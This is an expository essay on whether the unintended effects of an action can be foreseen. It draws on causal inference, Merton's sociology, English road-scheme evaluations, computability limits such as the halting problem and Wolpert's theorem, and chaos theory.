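# The limits of predicting all the unintended effects of an action

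## What counts as an unintended effect, and what counts as predicting it?

An unintended effect of an action is one the actor did not aim for. Writers on politics and economics have worried about such effects for more than three centuries. In 1692 the philosopher John Locke opposed a bill in Parliament that would have cut the maximum interest rate from 6 percent to 4 percent. Its supporters wanted to help borrowers, but Locke argued that it would hurt them, because lenders would offer less credit and borrowers would end up paying for the tricks people used to get round the law. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, an encyclopedia entry by Rob Norton, describes this case and another from Vermont. The state banned roadside billboards in 1968 to protect its views, and businesses began putting up giant sculptures instead, including a sixteen-ton gorilla clutching a real Volkswagen, which a car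 dealer commissioned.

A careful enough legislator might have predicted that businesses would find some other way to catch a driver's eye, but predicting this particular gorilla is a different matter. Whether anyone can predict all the unintended effects of an action depends to a surprising degree on which kind of prediction is required, so the terms need to be defined first.

### Effects as differences

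The effect of an action is the difference between what happens if somebody takes it and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a town opens a new road to carry through traffic around its centre. Before the opening, 10,000 vehicles a day used the High Street, and a year later 9,000 do. The road may not have caused the whole drop. If a factory closed that year or fuel became more expensive, some of the drop would have happened anyway.

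Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, put this into notation, drawing on earlier work by the statistician Donald Rubin. Let *u* be the thing acted on (the town), *t* the action (opening the road), *c* the alternative (not opening it) and *Y* whatever quantity is of interest (vehicles a day on the High Street). The effect of *t* on *u* is then

$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

If the High Street would have carried 9,400 vehicles without the road, the road's effect is 9,000 − 9,400 = −400 vehicles, less than half the change between the before and after counts.

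On this definition, an effect is always relative to some alternative. The road has one effect compared with doing nothing and another compared with a new bus service. Nobody ever observes an effect, because the town either opens the road or doesn't, so one of the two numbers is always missing. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In everyday life, people get round it by assuming that things would otherwise have stayed as they were. Someone who flicks a switch credits the switch with the light because the light was not flashing on and off by itself beforehand. Statisticians compare many units, some exposed to the action and some not, and estimate the average effect, $E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$, where $E$ stands for the average over the whole population. This gives a figure for towns in general, but not the road's effect on this one. Both methods rest on assumptions that Holland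 described as usually untestable. So even in hindsight, checking a prediction means comparing it with another estimate.

National Highways' *Major Enhancements evaluation approach* (2026) describes how the company, which runs England's main roads, checks its projects after they open. Until 2024, its evaluators compared traffic before and after a project and commented on what else had changed. They now explicitly estimate what traffic would have been without the project, using national statistics for the same region and type of road. The forecasts made before construction also come in pairs, one with the project and one without, and the predicted effect is the difference between them. If both forecasts are too high by 500 vehicles, the predicted effect can still be exactly right. A forecaster who predicts traffic on the finished road perfectly can still get the effect wrong by misjudging what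 traffic would have been without the project.

Defining a cause as something that makes a difference runs into trouble when a backup would have produced the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes such a case, which David Lewis had to address because his 1973 theory of causation starts from that idea. One assassin shoots and kills a dictator, while a second holds back only because he sees her pull the trigger. He would have killed the dictator if she hadn't, so her shot made no difference to whether the dictator died, even though it plainly killed him. Lewis's solution was to trace a chain of steps, from her aim to the bullet in flight to the death, each depending on the one before. Similarly, if the county would have built the same road had the town refused, the town's decision has almost no effect, although the town's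 road carries all the traffic. This seems the right answer for somebody choosing between actions, since the choice changes little, but it is less obviously right for somebody assigning blame. This report uses "effect" to mean the difference an action makes, and sets questions of blame aside for now.

### Unintended, unanticipated, unwelcome

An unanticipated effect is one that the actor did not foresee, which is a separate matter from whether the actor aimed at it and from whether anyone is glad of it. Some imagined effects of the road show how the answers come apart:

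| Effect of the new road | Part of the aim? | Foreseen by the town? | Welcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicker trips past the centre | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noise for the houses beside it | No | Yes | No |
| Cleaner air outside the old school | No | Yes | Yes |
| The last petrol station on the old route closes | No | No | No |
| Rare orchids spread along the new verge | No | No | Yes |

No row pairs "part of the aim" with "not foreseen", because nobody can aim at an effect without thinking of it. The noise is the difficult case because it is unintended even though the town knew about it all along.

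Common usage no longer separates unintended effects from unanticipated ones. Norton's Econlib entry opens by treating the two words as synonyms, but then gives an example of an effect that is anticipated and still unintended, in which a nation bans abortion on moral grounds while knowing that more unwanted children will be born. Robert K. Merton, the American sociologist who made the subject a field of study, called his 1936 article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" and kept almost entirely to that word. In his later book *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he used the two words interchangeably. By then he was trying to explain customs by functions that the participants never had in mind, so he was interested in the absence of intention. A rain dance, for example, brings no rain but holds the group together. The book was enormously influential, and from the early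 1960s "unintended" overtook "unanticipated" in print, with the added suggestion that nobody had foreseen the effect.

People often foresee effects they do not intend. A doctor who prescribes a drug foresees its side effects and accepts them for the sake of the cure. China's one-child policy is a grimmer case. By 2010 the country recorded 118 boys born for every 100 girls, and writers on the policy commonly list the imbalance among its unintended consequences. Susan Greenhalgh's history of the policy, *Just One Child* (2008), reports that officials had foreseen the danger, went ahead, and kept scholars from discussing it. Calling such an outcome unintended, without saying that it was foreseen, makes a decision look like a mistake. It also distorts estimates of how much people can foresee, because a side effect that the actor foresaw and accepted was predicted successfully, however bad the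 result.

Whether an effect was anticipated also depends on who was doing the anticipating. Locke foresaw harm to borrowers that the bill's supporters either missed or denied, so a critic can anticipate an effect that the actor does not. A person can also foresee an effect without expecting it to happen. *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology* divides anticipated but undesired effects into the probable and the improbable. An engineer who gave the embankment a one-in-a-hundred chance of slipping anticipated the slip, even if it surprises everyone when it happens. Such improbable effects are different from effects that nobody has conceived of.

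### Merton's five sources

Merton's article remains the usual starting point for explaining why people fail to anticipate effects. The first source of failure he gave is ignorance, as when the town does not know how many drivers now avoid the centre but would come back if it were quieter. The second is error, especially the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again, as when the council copies a road that succeeded in a town with a different layout. The third is what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", as when the council wants quick journeys so badly that it does not consider anything else. Basic values can have the same result, because people who feel bound to act in a certain way may not ask where it leads. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, which produces the wealth that undermines it. Finally, a public prediction can change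 people's behaviour so that the prediction does not come true.

Later writers count the sources of unintended effects differently. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, lists complexity separately from ignorance. There is a good case for separating them, because even after a traffic survey has told the town what it didn't know about its drivers, it is still difficult to work out how thousands of drivers, shops and bus routes will affect one another.

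The list also mixes two kinds of failure. Ignorance, complexity and self-defeating forecasts can defeat someone who is trying hard to predict, while interest and values mostly stop people from trying. Norton's entry rightly separates this wilful ignorance from genuine ignorance. Error falls between the two kinds. If people failed to predict an effect because they weren't looking for it, their failure is only weak evidence that it was unpredictable. For example, the council's failure to ask about the petrol station doesn't show whether it could have found an answer.

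Merton warned against an empty use of the first item. Saying that the town would have foreseen the closure if it had known enough is circular, because "enough" here just means enough to foresee it. An explanation has to specify what knowledge was missing and whether anybody could have had it at the time of the decision.

He also pointed out that time and energy are scarce, and that people need them for other things besides working out consequences. If the town spends another two years studying the road, it has two more years of lorries on the High Street, and the delay has unintended effects of its own. So it can be sensible to stop looking while there are still effects to find. Some effects go unforeseen because finding them would not have been worth the effort, and we learn little from them about the limits of prediction itself.

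### Four grades of prediction

"The town predicted the effect on traffic" could describe any of these:

- **The exact outcome.** In its third year the road will take 412 vehicles a day off the High Street.
- **A probability for each outcome.** There is a 60 percent chance of a fall of more than 300 vehicles, a 30 percent chance of a smaller fall and a 10 percent chance of no fall or a rise.
- **The direction of change.** Traffic on the High Street will be lower than it would have been.
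- **The general kind of change.** The road will alter where people shop, though nobody can say which shops will gain.

An exact prediction is the most informative kind, but it is nearly always wrong by some margin. Probabilities better reflect the forecaster's uncertainty, but a single outcome can hardly refute them. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that traffic will rise, and it does, the forecast may still have been sound. Testing probabilities takes many forecasts.

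Even direction can be harder than it looks. The Department for Transport's *Local authority major schemes meta evaluation report 2025 appendix* (2025) includes the widening of the A421, an English main road, into a dual carriageway. The speed that the fastest 15 percent of vehicles exceed went up by more than half. Anyone reasoning from speed alone would have predicted more collisions, and the local evaluators reported fewer, with no deaths in the first year. (One year on one road is thin evidence. National Highways gave up its own one-year checks because they often had too little data to support significant conclusions.)

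Predicting only the general kind of change can be enough to act on. For example, a town that expects some disruption among its shops can set aside money for whichever ones suffer.

### Probabilities, base rates and horizons

Holland treats a probability as a proportion. If 60 of 100 similar towns saw a large fall in traffic, the probability of a large fall among them is 0.6. The council cares about one town, which will either see a large fall or not. The council's 60 percent is a credence, the probability that a person assigns to a claim. The council can reasonably base that credence on the proportion among similar towns. This proportion is the base rate, or how often an outcome has followed in similar past cases.

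Roads have better base rates than most actions do. *Post Opening Project Evaluation of Major Schemes (2019)* draws on 85 follow-up studies of major English roads and reports that the schemes met 90 percent of their objectives. A council could start from that figure and adjust for how its own plan differs, but the figure is a base rate only for intended effects. The record on side effects is patchier. The Department for Transport's *Local Authority Major Schemes Meta-evaluation report 2025* (2025) reviews 36 local schemes and includes before-and-after figures for collisions and for nitrogen dioxide in the air. But a summary of the department's previous review, Knowledge Hub's *DfT Local Major Schemes Meta Evaluation*, notes that many wider impacts went unexamined, so that review can't provide base rates for them.

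Expected value turns a list of possible outcomes into one number, the average of their values, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the road has a 60 percent chance of bringing a net benefit of £40 million, a 30 percent chance of £10 million and a 10 percent chance of a £30 million loss. Then its expected value is

$$0.6 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-30) = 24,$$

or £24 million. None of the outcomes on the list is worth £24 million, so this is no forecast of what will happen. It is a way of comparing the road with other uses of the money, and it is only as good as the list. An outcome that the council left off adds nothing to the sum, however terrible it would be.

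The prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecast stays more accurate than a guess from long-run averages. If the town's traffic model is more accurate for the first eight years than assuming traffic will grow at its usual rate, and no more accurate after that, its horizon is eight years. According to National Highways, road appraisals tend to cover 30 to 60 years, but the follow-up typically takes place three years after opening and is used to inform judgements about the entire period. Doing well at year three is a real test of a forecast, but the same forecast may be no better than a guess from long-run averages at year forty.

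### Three demands

People who ask whether an action's effects are predictable may have one of three standards in mind. The strictest is to foresee every effect, so a predictor fails by missing even a trivial one. A narrower standard is to foresee every serious harm. The predictor can then miss trivial effects, but not those that could lead to serious harm, such as a blocked drain that causes an embankment to collapse. The least demanding standard is to foresee most serious harms, which a predictor can meet while still occasionally missing a disaster.

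An argument against the first demand, predicting every effect, may not apply to the third, predicting most serious harms. Proving that no council could list all the effects of a road gives no reason to think that councils usually miss the dangerous ones. Nor does a good record of predicting most serious harms guarantee that a council will predict the next one. That record is difficult to establish, because "most" requires a count of all the serious harms, including any that nobody traced back to the road. It also depends on whether harms are weighted by severity, as when a council predicts ten minor injuries but misses a bridge collapse.

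Each demand to predict unintended effects means little until someone specifies how precise the prediction must be. Almost anyone can foresee every serious harm from a road if "people may be hurt, and some may lose money" is an acceptable forecast, but no traffic model can predict exactly where and when each harm will occur.

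## What would it take to foresee every effect?

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at a single moment. If it could also analyse all this information, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. Laplace was illustrating determinism, the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time.

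To foresee every effect of the town's new road, the demon would need:

- the complete present state of the world;
- the correct laws;
- enough computing power to apply them;
- some way of including itself in the calculation, if it is part of the world it is predicting.

Laplace's description covers everything on this list except the last item, which philosophers took up in the twentieth century.

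The demon would also have to calculate two futures, one with the road and one without it, and only one of them is real. To calculate the other, it has to change the present state so that the council votes no, which it could do in many ways. A councillor might change her mind, or she might miss the meeting because her train broke down, which would make the other passengers late too. So even with complete knowledge of the real world, the demon can't determine the road's effects until someone specifies the alternative.

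### The present state and the laws

Nobody can measure the present state exactly. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, point out that a position may be a number with endless digits, which no finite memory can hold. Rounding it introduces an error, and in some systems small errors grow quickly. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing a book by the philosopher Karl Popper in the London Review of Books, rejected Laplace's argument partly because no calculator smaller than the universe could contain the necessary information.

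Ismael (2019) adds a subtler problem in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*. Suppose the demon has a list of every event it has detected. Under Newton's laws, that list is compatible with many different futures, because there could be another object, not on the list, whose pull changes what happens next. The list determines the future only if it is complete, and further observation cannot establish that it is. Relativity doesn't remove this problem. Light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, so someone forecasting radio reception ten minutes from now can't yet have seen a flare erupting now.

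A council doesn't need the state of the whole universe, of course. It needs the parts that make a noticeable difference to the town. But even a small model can have an enormous number of possible states. Suppose the council's model has 300 yes-or-no variables, such as whether each shop is open and whether each junction is blocked. The number of combinations is

$$2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90},$$

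which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at around $10^{80}$.

Even with this many combinations, the council only has to run the model twice, once with the road and once without, if it knows the starting state and the model's rules are deterministic. Nearly all the other combinations describe towns that don't exist.

If the council doesn't know the values of ten variables, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible starting states, and a laptop could try them all. With 50 unknown variables there are about $10^{15}$, which would take more than 35 years to try at a million runs a second. The council could still run a random sample of 10,000, which would usually be enough to estimate the probability of a traffic jam to within about one percentage point, assuming the model is right.

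Sampling is much worse at finding rare disasters than common ones. If one in a million possible starting states leads to a collapse, 10,000 random runs have a 99 percent chance of missing it. This is one reason foreseeing every serious harm is much harder than foreseeing most of them. Sometimes a single argument can cover all the states. For example, an engineer who shows that a bridge can hold the heaviest load that fits on it doesn't have to consider each possible arrangement of lorries.

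Laplace had Newton's laws of motion in mind, and nobody has comparable laws for how shoppers behave. Even if shoppers are made of particles that obey physics, nobody could use particle physics to work out which shops will close. Forecasters use simplified models instead, and a model can fit the past well and still be wrong. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) repeats a saying from economics that no theory can predict an economic crisis, while theories that can explain one are everywhere. If a model's rules are wrong, neither a perfect description of the present nor a faster computer will fix the forecast.

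### Systems without shortcuts

Even if the demon knows the state and the laws, it still has to work out what follows from them, and how long this takes depends on the system. Some systems have shortcuts. To find out where the minute hand of a clock will be in a million minutes, you can divide a million by 60 and keep the remainder, which is 40, instead of following the hand through 16,666 complete turns.

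In the 1980s the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems have no such shortcut, and that the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. He called this computational irreducibility. His examples were mostly cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. In one, called Rule 110, each cell is black or white. A cell will be black at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is black now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all black. This simple rule produces intricate patterns, and nobody knows a general formula that gives the millionth step without working through the earlier ones.

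A shortcut may exist even if nobody knows one. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) makes this distinction and describes Wolfram's general principle that simulating most non-trivial systems takes roughly as many steps as the systems themselves take. This principle is a conjecture, and for a long time it was unclear what would count as a proof. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) notes that irreducibility lacked a robust formal definition, and cites work suggesting that whether a problem is irreducible may depend on how it is represented.

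Let $f(n)$ be the state of a system after $n$ steps. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) defined the system as irreducible if, roughly, nobody can compute $f(n)$ without following nearly the same path as someone who computes $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and so on in order. They proved that no computation of an irreducible system's $n$th state can be faster than simulating it. But they had not shown that the famous examples meet the definition. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still listed this as unproven for Rule 110 and for Langton's ant, a simulated insect that turns left or right depending on the colour of its square, and repaints the square as it goes.

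Even if a system were proved irreducible, people could still foresee much of what it will do. A computer that goes through the same steps faster than the system does would reach the result first. Irreducibility also concerns the system's exact state, which people often don't care about. A mechanic can predict that the pressure in a car tyre will rise on a hot day, even though nobody can track every molecule inside it.

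### Questions that no general method can answer

Computing the state of an irreducible system after a million steps takes about a million steps, so the forecaster at least knows when the work will be finished. Questions about what a system will *ever* do can be harder, because the forecaster may not know when the work will end.

The standard example comes from Alan Turing, who in the 1930s described an idealised computer now called a Turing machine. It has a finite set of internal states and reads and writes symbols, one at a time, on an endless tape. This simple machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer program can. The halting problem is to determine whether a given machine, with a given starting tape, will eventually stop. Turing proved that no single method can do this for every machine and starting tape.

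No program can examine every program and input and always report correctly whether the program would stop. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D would take the text of a program and use H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If H reported that it would stop, D would go into an endless loop, and if H reported that it would run forever, D would stop. When run on its own text, D would therefore do the opposite of what H reported, so H could not always be correct.

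Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, carried this result over into physics by showing how the motion of a single particle could imitate a Turing machine. The construction works like this:

1. Write the machine's tape as the digits of the particle's position. The symbols on one side of the machine's reading head give one coordinate, and the symbols on the other side give the other. The machine's internal state goes into the digits as well.
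2. When the head moves along the tape, every digit shifts by one place. Geometrically, this stretches one coordinate and squeezes the other, just as multiplying a decimal by ten moves all its digits one place to the left.
3. Curved mirrors can do the stretching and squeezing by bouncing the particle around, and a finite number of mirrors is enough. Moore then softened the mirrors into a smooth landscape of forces.
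4. The machine stops exactly when the particle enters a certain region.

If a method could tell, for any starting point, whether the particle would ever enter that region, it would therefore solve the halting problem. No method can do that, so the question about the particle is undecidable, meaning no general procedure answers it correctly in every case. Moore extended this to nearly any question about the particle's long-run behaviour, including whether its path ever repeats.

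This is a different obstacle from chaos, in which small errors in the starting point ruin the forecast. No general method can predict Moore's particle even when its starting point is known exactly, and nearby paths typically separate more slowly than they do in a chaotic system. Physicists have since linked undecidable problems to a growing number of physical systems (Quanta Magazine, 2025). *On the predictability of coupled automata* (Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1991) proves that groups of identical automata under a shared control rule are either easy or hard to predict, depending on whether relabelling the automata's states leaves the rule unchanged. It also proves that no general procedure can determine whether a rule has this property, so there is no general way to tell the easy cases from the hard ones.

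The undecidable questions in Moore's system have no time limit. A forecaster can work out what the particle will do in any fixed number of steps by running the simulation for that many steps. A council appraising a road might ask whether an embankment will slip within 60 years. That question has a time limit, but the simulation could still be too slow to be useful.

The construction also needs unlimited precision, because more distant parts of the tape are encoded in ever finer digits of the particle's position. The slightest outside disturbance would scramble those digits. Moore called his examples somewhat contrived, though he thought it plausible that three bodies moving under gravity could be just as complex.

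Undecidability also doesn't make any particular case unanswerable. Moore gave the example of a machine that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. When he wrote, nobody knew whether it would stop. A few years later Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, so we now know it would run forever.

### A lamp that does the opposite

The program D makes H's prediction wrong by obtaining that prediction and then doing something else. The same method works with physical objects. Suppose a predictor must display ON or OFF at 11:59 to predict whether a lamp will be on or off at noon. A sensor reads the display, and a simple circuit sets the lamp to the opposite state.

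Let $P$ be the prediction and $A$ what the lamp does, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The wiring guarantees that $A = 1 - P$. A correct prediction requires $P = A$. Put together, these give

$$P = 1 - P,$$

so $P$ would have to be ½, which isn't one of the options. If the predictor displays ON, the lamp stays off, and if it displays OFF, the lamp comes on.

The lamp is an ordinary device. Ismael describes a similar box with a red light and a green light, and notes that any device that can compute a function with two values could serve the same purpose. The lamp is puzzling because, in a deterministic world, the state of the room at eleven o'clock already settles what the lamp will do at noon, so a predictor with complete information ought to be able to work it out.

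Suppose the predictor displays OFF whenever it can't find a consistent answer. The lamp will then come on at noon. As Rummens and Cuypers point out, the predictor can compute this but can't display it, because displaying ON would keep the lamp off. More information or a faster processor wouldn't help, as long as the circuit has time to react after 11:59.

Somebody watching through the window could write "on" in a notebook and be right, provided that the lamp doesn't respond to the notebook. Rummens and Cuypers extend this idea to an observer outside the universe, whose external prediction they distinguish from embedded prediction by something within it. In a deterministic universe, the earlier state fixes both the display and the lamp, so an external observer only has to work out the lamp's state from it. An embedded predictor's display is itself a physical event that has to match the lamp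 for the prediction to be correct, and the laws of nature don't guarantee that match.

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven used an argument of this kind to claim that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable, since people can also resolve to defy any prediction about themselves. But the lamp can make predictions about it false without free will or a brain, and an external observer could still predict both the lamp and the person. Syrakos, in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks the puzzle comes down to the obvious fact that nobody can predict something while acting to make the prediction false. That seems a fair description of the lamp, but it also rules out a predictor that can announce the right answer to every question, regardless of who or what receives it.

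Most things don't respond to predictions about them. An astronomer's computer pulls very slightly on Jupiter while calculating its orbit, because gravity has unlimited range, but Rummens and Cuypers note that the astronomer can safely ignore this. A town's shopkeepers are more like the lamp, because they read the council's forecasts and respond to them, though they don't always do the opposite of what was forecast. If they go along with a forecast, announcing it may even help to make it true.

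### Predictors inside the world they predict

Popper argued in 1950 that even under classical physics, with no quantum chance, a predictor could not foresee everything, because it could not fully foresee its own future. He imagined the predictor as a physical machine and gave three arguments, which Rummens and Cuypers summarise. Two of them are about self-description. The machine needs a description of its own state to predict itself, but writing the description down changes that state and makes the description out of date. The machine also cannot hold enough information about itself. These arguments assume a machine with limited storage that has to describe itself in full, so they don't rule out an accurate forecast of something else or a rough forecast of the machine's own behaviour.

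Popper's remaining argument draws on Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer to predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it then has. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a predictor that prints an easily predicted error message whenever it receives such a question. The argument therefore assumes that the machine will try to answer, which it needn't do. They add that Popper seems to have admitted that his case was not fully convincing. Takács goes much further, concluding from the paradox of predictability that an omniscient predictor can't exist "even in a Platonic sense". This seems too strong, since the lamp poses no problem for an observer outside the universe.

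Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a more general result from fewer assumptions. Let $U$ be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow, and let $u$ be one of them. An inference device is anything with two features:

- a setup $X(u)$, which includes how somebody has programmed it and which question it is supposed to answer;
- a conclusion $Y(u)$, which is +1 for yes or −1 for no, with each answer occurring in at least one history.

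The device *infers* a quantity $\Gamma(u)$, such as the number of cars on the High Street next Tuesday, if for each possible value $\gamma$ some setup guarantees a correct answer to "is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?" That is, in every history with that setup, $Y(u)$ is $+1$ if $\Gamma(u) = \gamma$ and $-1$ if it doesn't.

The theorem is that for every device there is some yes-or-no quantity that it can't infer. To see why, let $\Gamma(u) = -Y(u)$, the opposite of whatever the device concludes. A correct answer to "is $\Gamma$ equal to +1?" would have to be yes exactly when $-Y(u) = +1$, which is to say exactly when the answer is no. That is impossible in any history. In plain English, nobody who has to say yes or no can correctly answer the question "Will you say no?" ("Will you say yes?" is easy, because either answer is right.)

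Wolpert gives a version of this argument that is about the state of the universe and needs no special lamp. In some possible states of a classical universe, a computer's display shows YES at 11:59. The laws of physics carry each of these states forward to a state at noon, and $H$ is the set of those noon states. The computer is asked whether the universe will be outside $H$ at noon, and its display shows the answer at 11:59. If it shows YES, it is wrong, because the universe will be inside $H$. If it shows NO, it is also wrong, because different states don't merge into one in classical physics, so the universe will be outside $H$. The rest of the universe takes the place of the lamp, because its state at noon depends on what the display showed a minute earlier.

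The theorem assumes that the device's conclusion is part of the history it describes, that the conclusion can come out either way, and that the device must be right in every history consistent with its setup, not just in nearly all of them. The theorem makes no assumptions about chaos, quantum mechanics, the speed of light or the computer's power. It holds even if the programmer puts the correct answer into the program.

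In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert considered whether Laplace could get around the theorem by building a second demon to answer the question the first cannot. This fails because the two demons together make up a single device, to which the theorem also applies. The theorem holds even if the universe has only finitely many possible states, so it doesn't depend on infinitely many digits or an infinitely long tape.

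### From a universal predictor to a particular harm

Wolpert's theorem is that for every predictor there is a question it can't be sure of answering correctly. It is easy to slide from this to the claim that there is a question no predictor can answer. The second claim doesn't follow, and in Wolpert's framework it is false, since he also proved that for any single quantity there is some device that infers it. (This is a mathematical statement about pairs of functions. It doesn't mean that anyone could build the device, or would know which one to build.)

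The theorem therefore doesn't show that the collapse of a particular embankment was unforeseeable. It proves that every predictor has at least one failure, but not that the failures are common or involve anything dangerous. A predictor that went wrong only when asked about its own answers would satisfy the theorem, and it could still warn the council about every blocked drain in the county. To show that a harm was unforeseeable, somebody has to identify what prevented the prediction, such as a measurement that nobody could have taken or a calculation that nobody could have finished in time.

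Moore's result has a similar limit, because it rules out a single procedure that works for all starting points but not a correct answer about any particular one. These proofs rule out a predictor that is both universal and certain, which foreseeing every effect in exact detail would require. They don't settle whether a good forecaster could foresee most, or even all, serious harms.

It is more useful to ask how accurate a forecast of a particular system could be. Xu and colleagues review attempts to measure this. They treat predictability as the upper limit on a forecast's accuracy, which depends on where the system falls between complete regularity and complete randomness. If the best existing forecasts are well below the limit, it may be worth building better ones, but if they are already close to it, more effort won't achieve much. They give the example of farmers who need weather forecasts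 to be 80 percent accurate. If forecasts can reach that standard for only ten days ahead, spending large sums on monthly ones would be pointless.

### If physics involves chance

So far we have assumed that the demon's world is deterministic. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, the present state of the world determines only the probabilities of what happens next, although some physicists favour interpretations without fundamental chance. If fundamental chance exists, the demon could know the state and the laws perfectly and still be unable to predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay. It could only give the correct probability of each outcome.

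In many cases, the randomness of single events would hardly matter. Each atom of a radioactive substance has a 50 percent chance of decaying within one half-life, but in a sample of a trillion atoms, the number that decay will typically be within about 0.0001 percent of half a trillion. Chance makes a practical difference when something magnifies a single event, as when one mutation in one cell starts a tumour.

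If chance events can influence the traffic on the High Street, there may be no fact about exactly how many vehicles would have come without the road, only a probability for each possible number. The road's effect would then be the change it makes to those probabilities. A forecast of "412 fewer vehicles a day in the third year" would be too precise, because there would be no exact difference to predict.

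Adding chance weakens Moore's construction, which needs a particle that is never jolted at random. But a universal predictor is still impossible, because Wolpert's theorem doesn't depend on determinism, and he also derived limits for devices that give probabilities. Harms can also be foreseen despite chance. If the road raises the chance of a fatal crash from 1 percent to 3 percent a year, a forecaster who says so has predicted that effect completely, whether or not anybody dies.

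## How fast do small errors in a forecast grow?

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, re-ran a simple computer model of the weather that had a dozen variables. For one of them, he typed .506 instead of .506127. According to Campbell (2025) in National Geographic, the new forecast was dramatically different. The model's rules were the same both times and left nothing to chance, so the difference came from changing one number by about one part in 4,000.

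Any measurement of the atmosphere or a town has some error, so how far ahead a forecast is useful depends on how fast that error grows.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A system is chaotic if small differences at the start grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. A toy example is easier to follow than the weather. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by ten, drop whatever is to the left of the decimal point, and repeat. This is what happens to Lorenz's two numbers:

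| Step | Starting from 0.506127 | Starting from 0.506 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.506127 | 0.506 | 0.000127 |
| 1 | 0.06127 | 0.06 | 0.00127 |
| 2 | 0.6127 | 0.6 | 0.0127 |
| 3 | 0.127 | 0 | 0.127 |

The difference grows tenfold at every step. After three steps, a forecaster who knew only the first three digits has no information left to forecast from. Each additional correct digit would extend the forecast by one step.

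The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let $\delta$ be the error at the start, and suppose that errors multiply by $e^{\lambda t}$ over a time $t$. (Mathematicians call the growth rate $\lambda$ the Lyapunov exponent.) If the forecaster can tolerate an error of up to $\Delta$, the forecast stops being useful when

$$\delta e^{\lambda t} = \Delta.$$

Dividing both sides by $\delta$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

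$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right).$$

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so even large improvements in accuracy extend it by little. Suppose errors double every five days, so that $\lambda = (\ln 2)/5 \approx 0.139$ per day. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds $(\ln 10)/0.139 \approx 16.6$ days to the horizon. The next tenfold improvement adds another 16.6 days, although it is presumably much harder to achieve. Extending the horizon by a year would require shrinking the starting error by a factor of $2^{73}$, or about $10^{22}$.

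Still, the formula doesn't set a final limit on how far ahead you can forecast. *Deterministic nonperiodic flow* (Lorenz, 1963) studied deterministic systems that never settle down or repeat themselves, and its three-equation model became the standard example of chaos. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) points out that in this model you can forecast as far ahead as you like if you make the starting error small enough.

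*Predictability in the large* (Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues, 1996) calls the formula a rough estimate. The formula assumes that both the starting error and the tolerance are small, and it uses an average growth rate, although the actual rate varies from one state to another. Palmer illustrates this variation with Lorenz's three equations. He draws a small ring around a starting point to represent the uncertainty about it, and follows every point on the ring. From some starting points the ring hardly spreads, but from others it soon stretches across the whole range of possible states. So although day-to-day weather is predictable for about two weeks on average, the horizon is longer on some days and shorter on others.

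Weather forecasters estimate the horizon for a given day by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts (typically 50) that start from slightly different states. The longer the forecasts stay close together, the more predictable the weather is.

### Where the two weeks came from

People often credit the two-week limit to Lorenz. In *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, Shen, Pielke and colleagues review papers from the 1960s and connect the limit instead with an estimate that errors double every five days. That estimate came from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who had measured how errors grew in an early computer model of the global atmosphere. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

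A doubling time alone doesn't set a limit on forecasting. The limit also depends on the starting error, and under the exponential formula a smaller starting error always means a longer horizon. The doubling time was also uncertain. Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, put it at about three days for large weather patterns. At that rate, a tenfold better measurement would extend the forecast by ten days, instead of the 16.6 days implied by a five-day doubling time.

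### Why perfect data might not help

The 1972 talk also described a more serious obstacle. Errors in large weather patterns double in about three days, but errors in the positions of individual clouds double in hours or less. After a day or so, the errors in the clouds cause errors in the large patterns, which then grow as if they had been there from the start. Halving the errors in the large patterns would extend the forecast by three days if nothing else interfered, but halving the errors in the fine detail would be very difficult and would extend it by hours at most.

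In a 1969 paper, Lorenz divided atmospheric motion into 21 sizes, from 40,000 kilometres down to 38 metres, each half the size of the one before. He then calculated how long an error confined to the smallest size would take to make the forecast useless at each size. It took about three minutes at 38 metres and 16.8 days at 40,000 kilometres.

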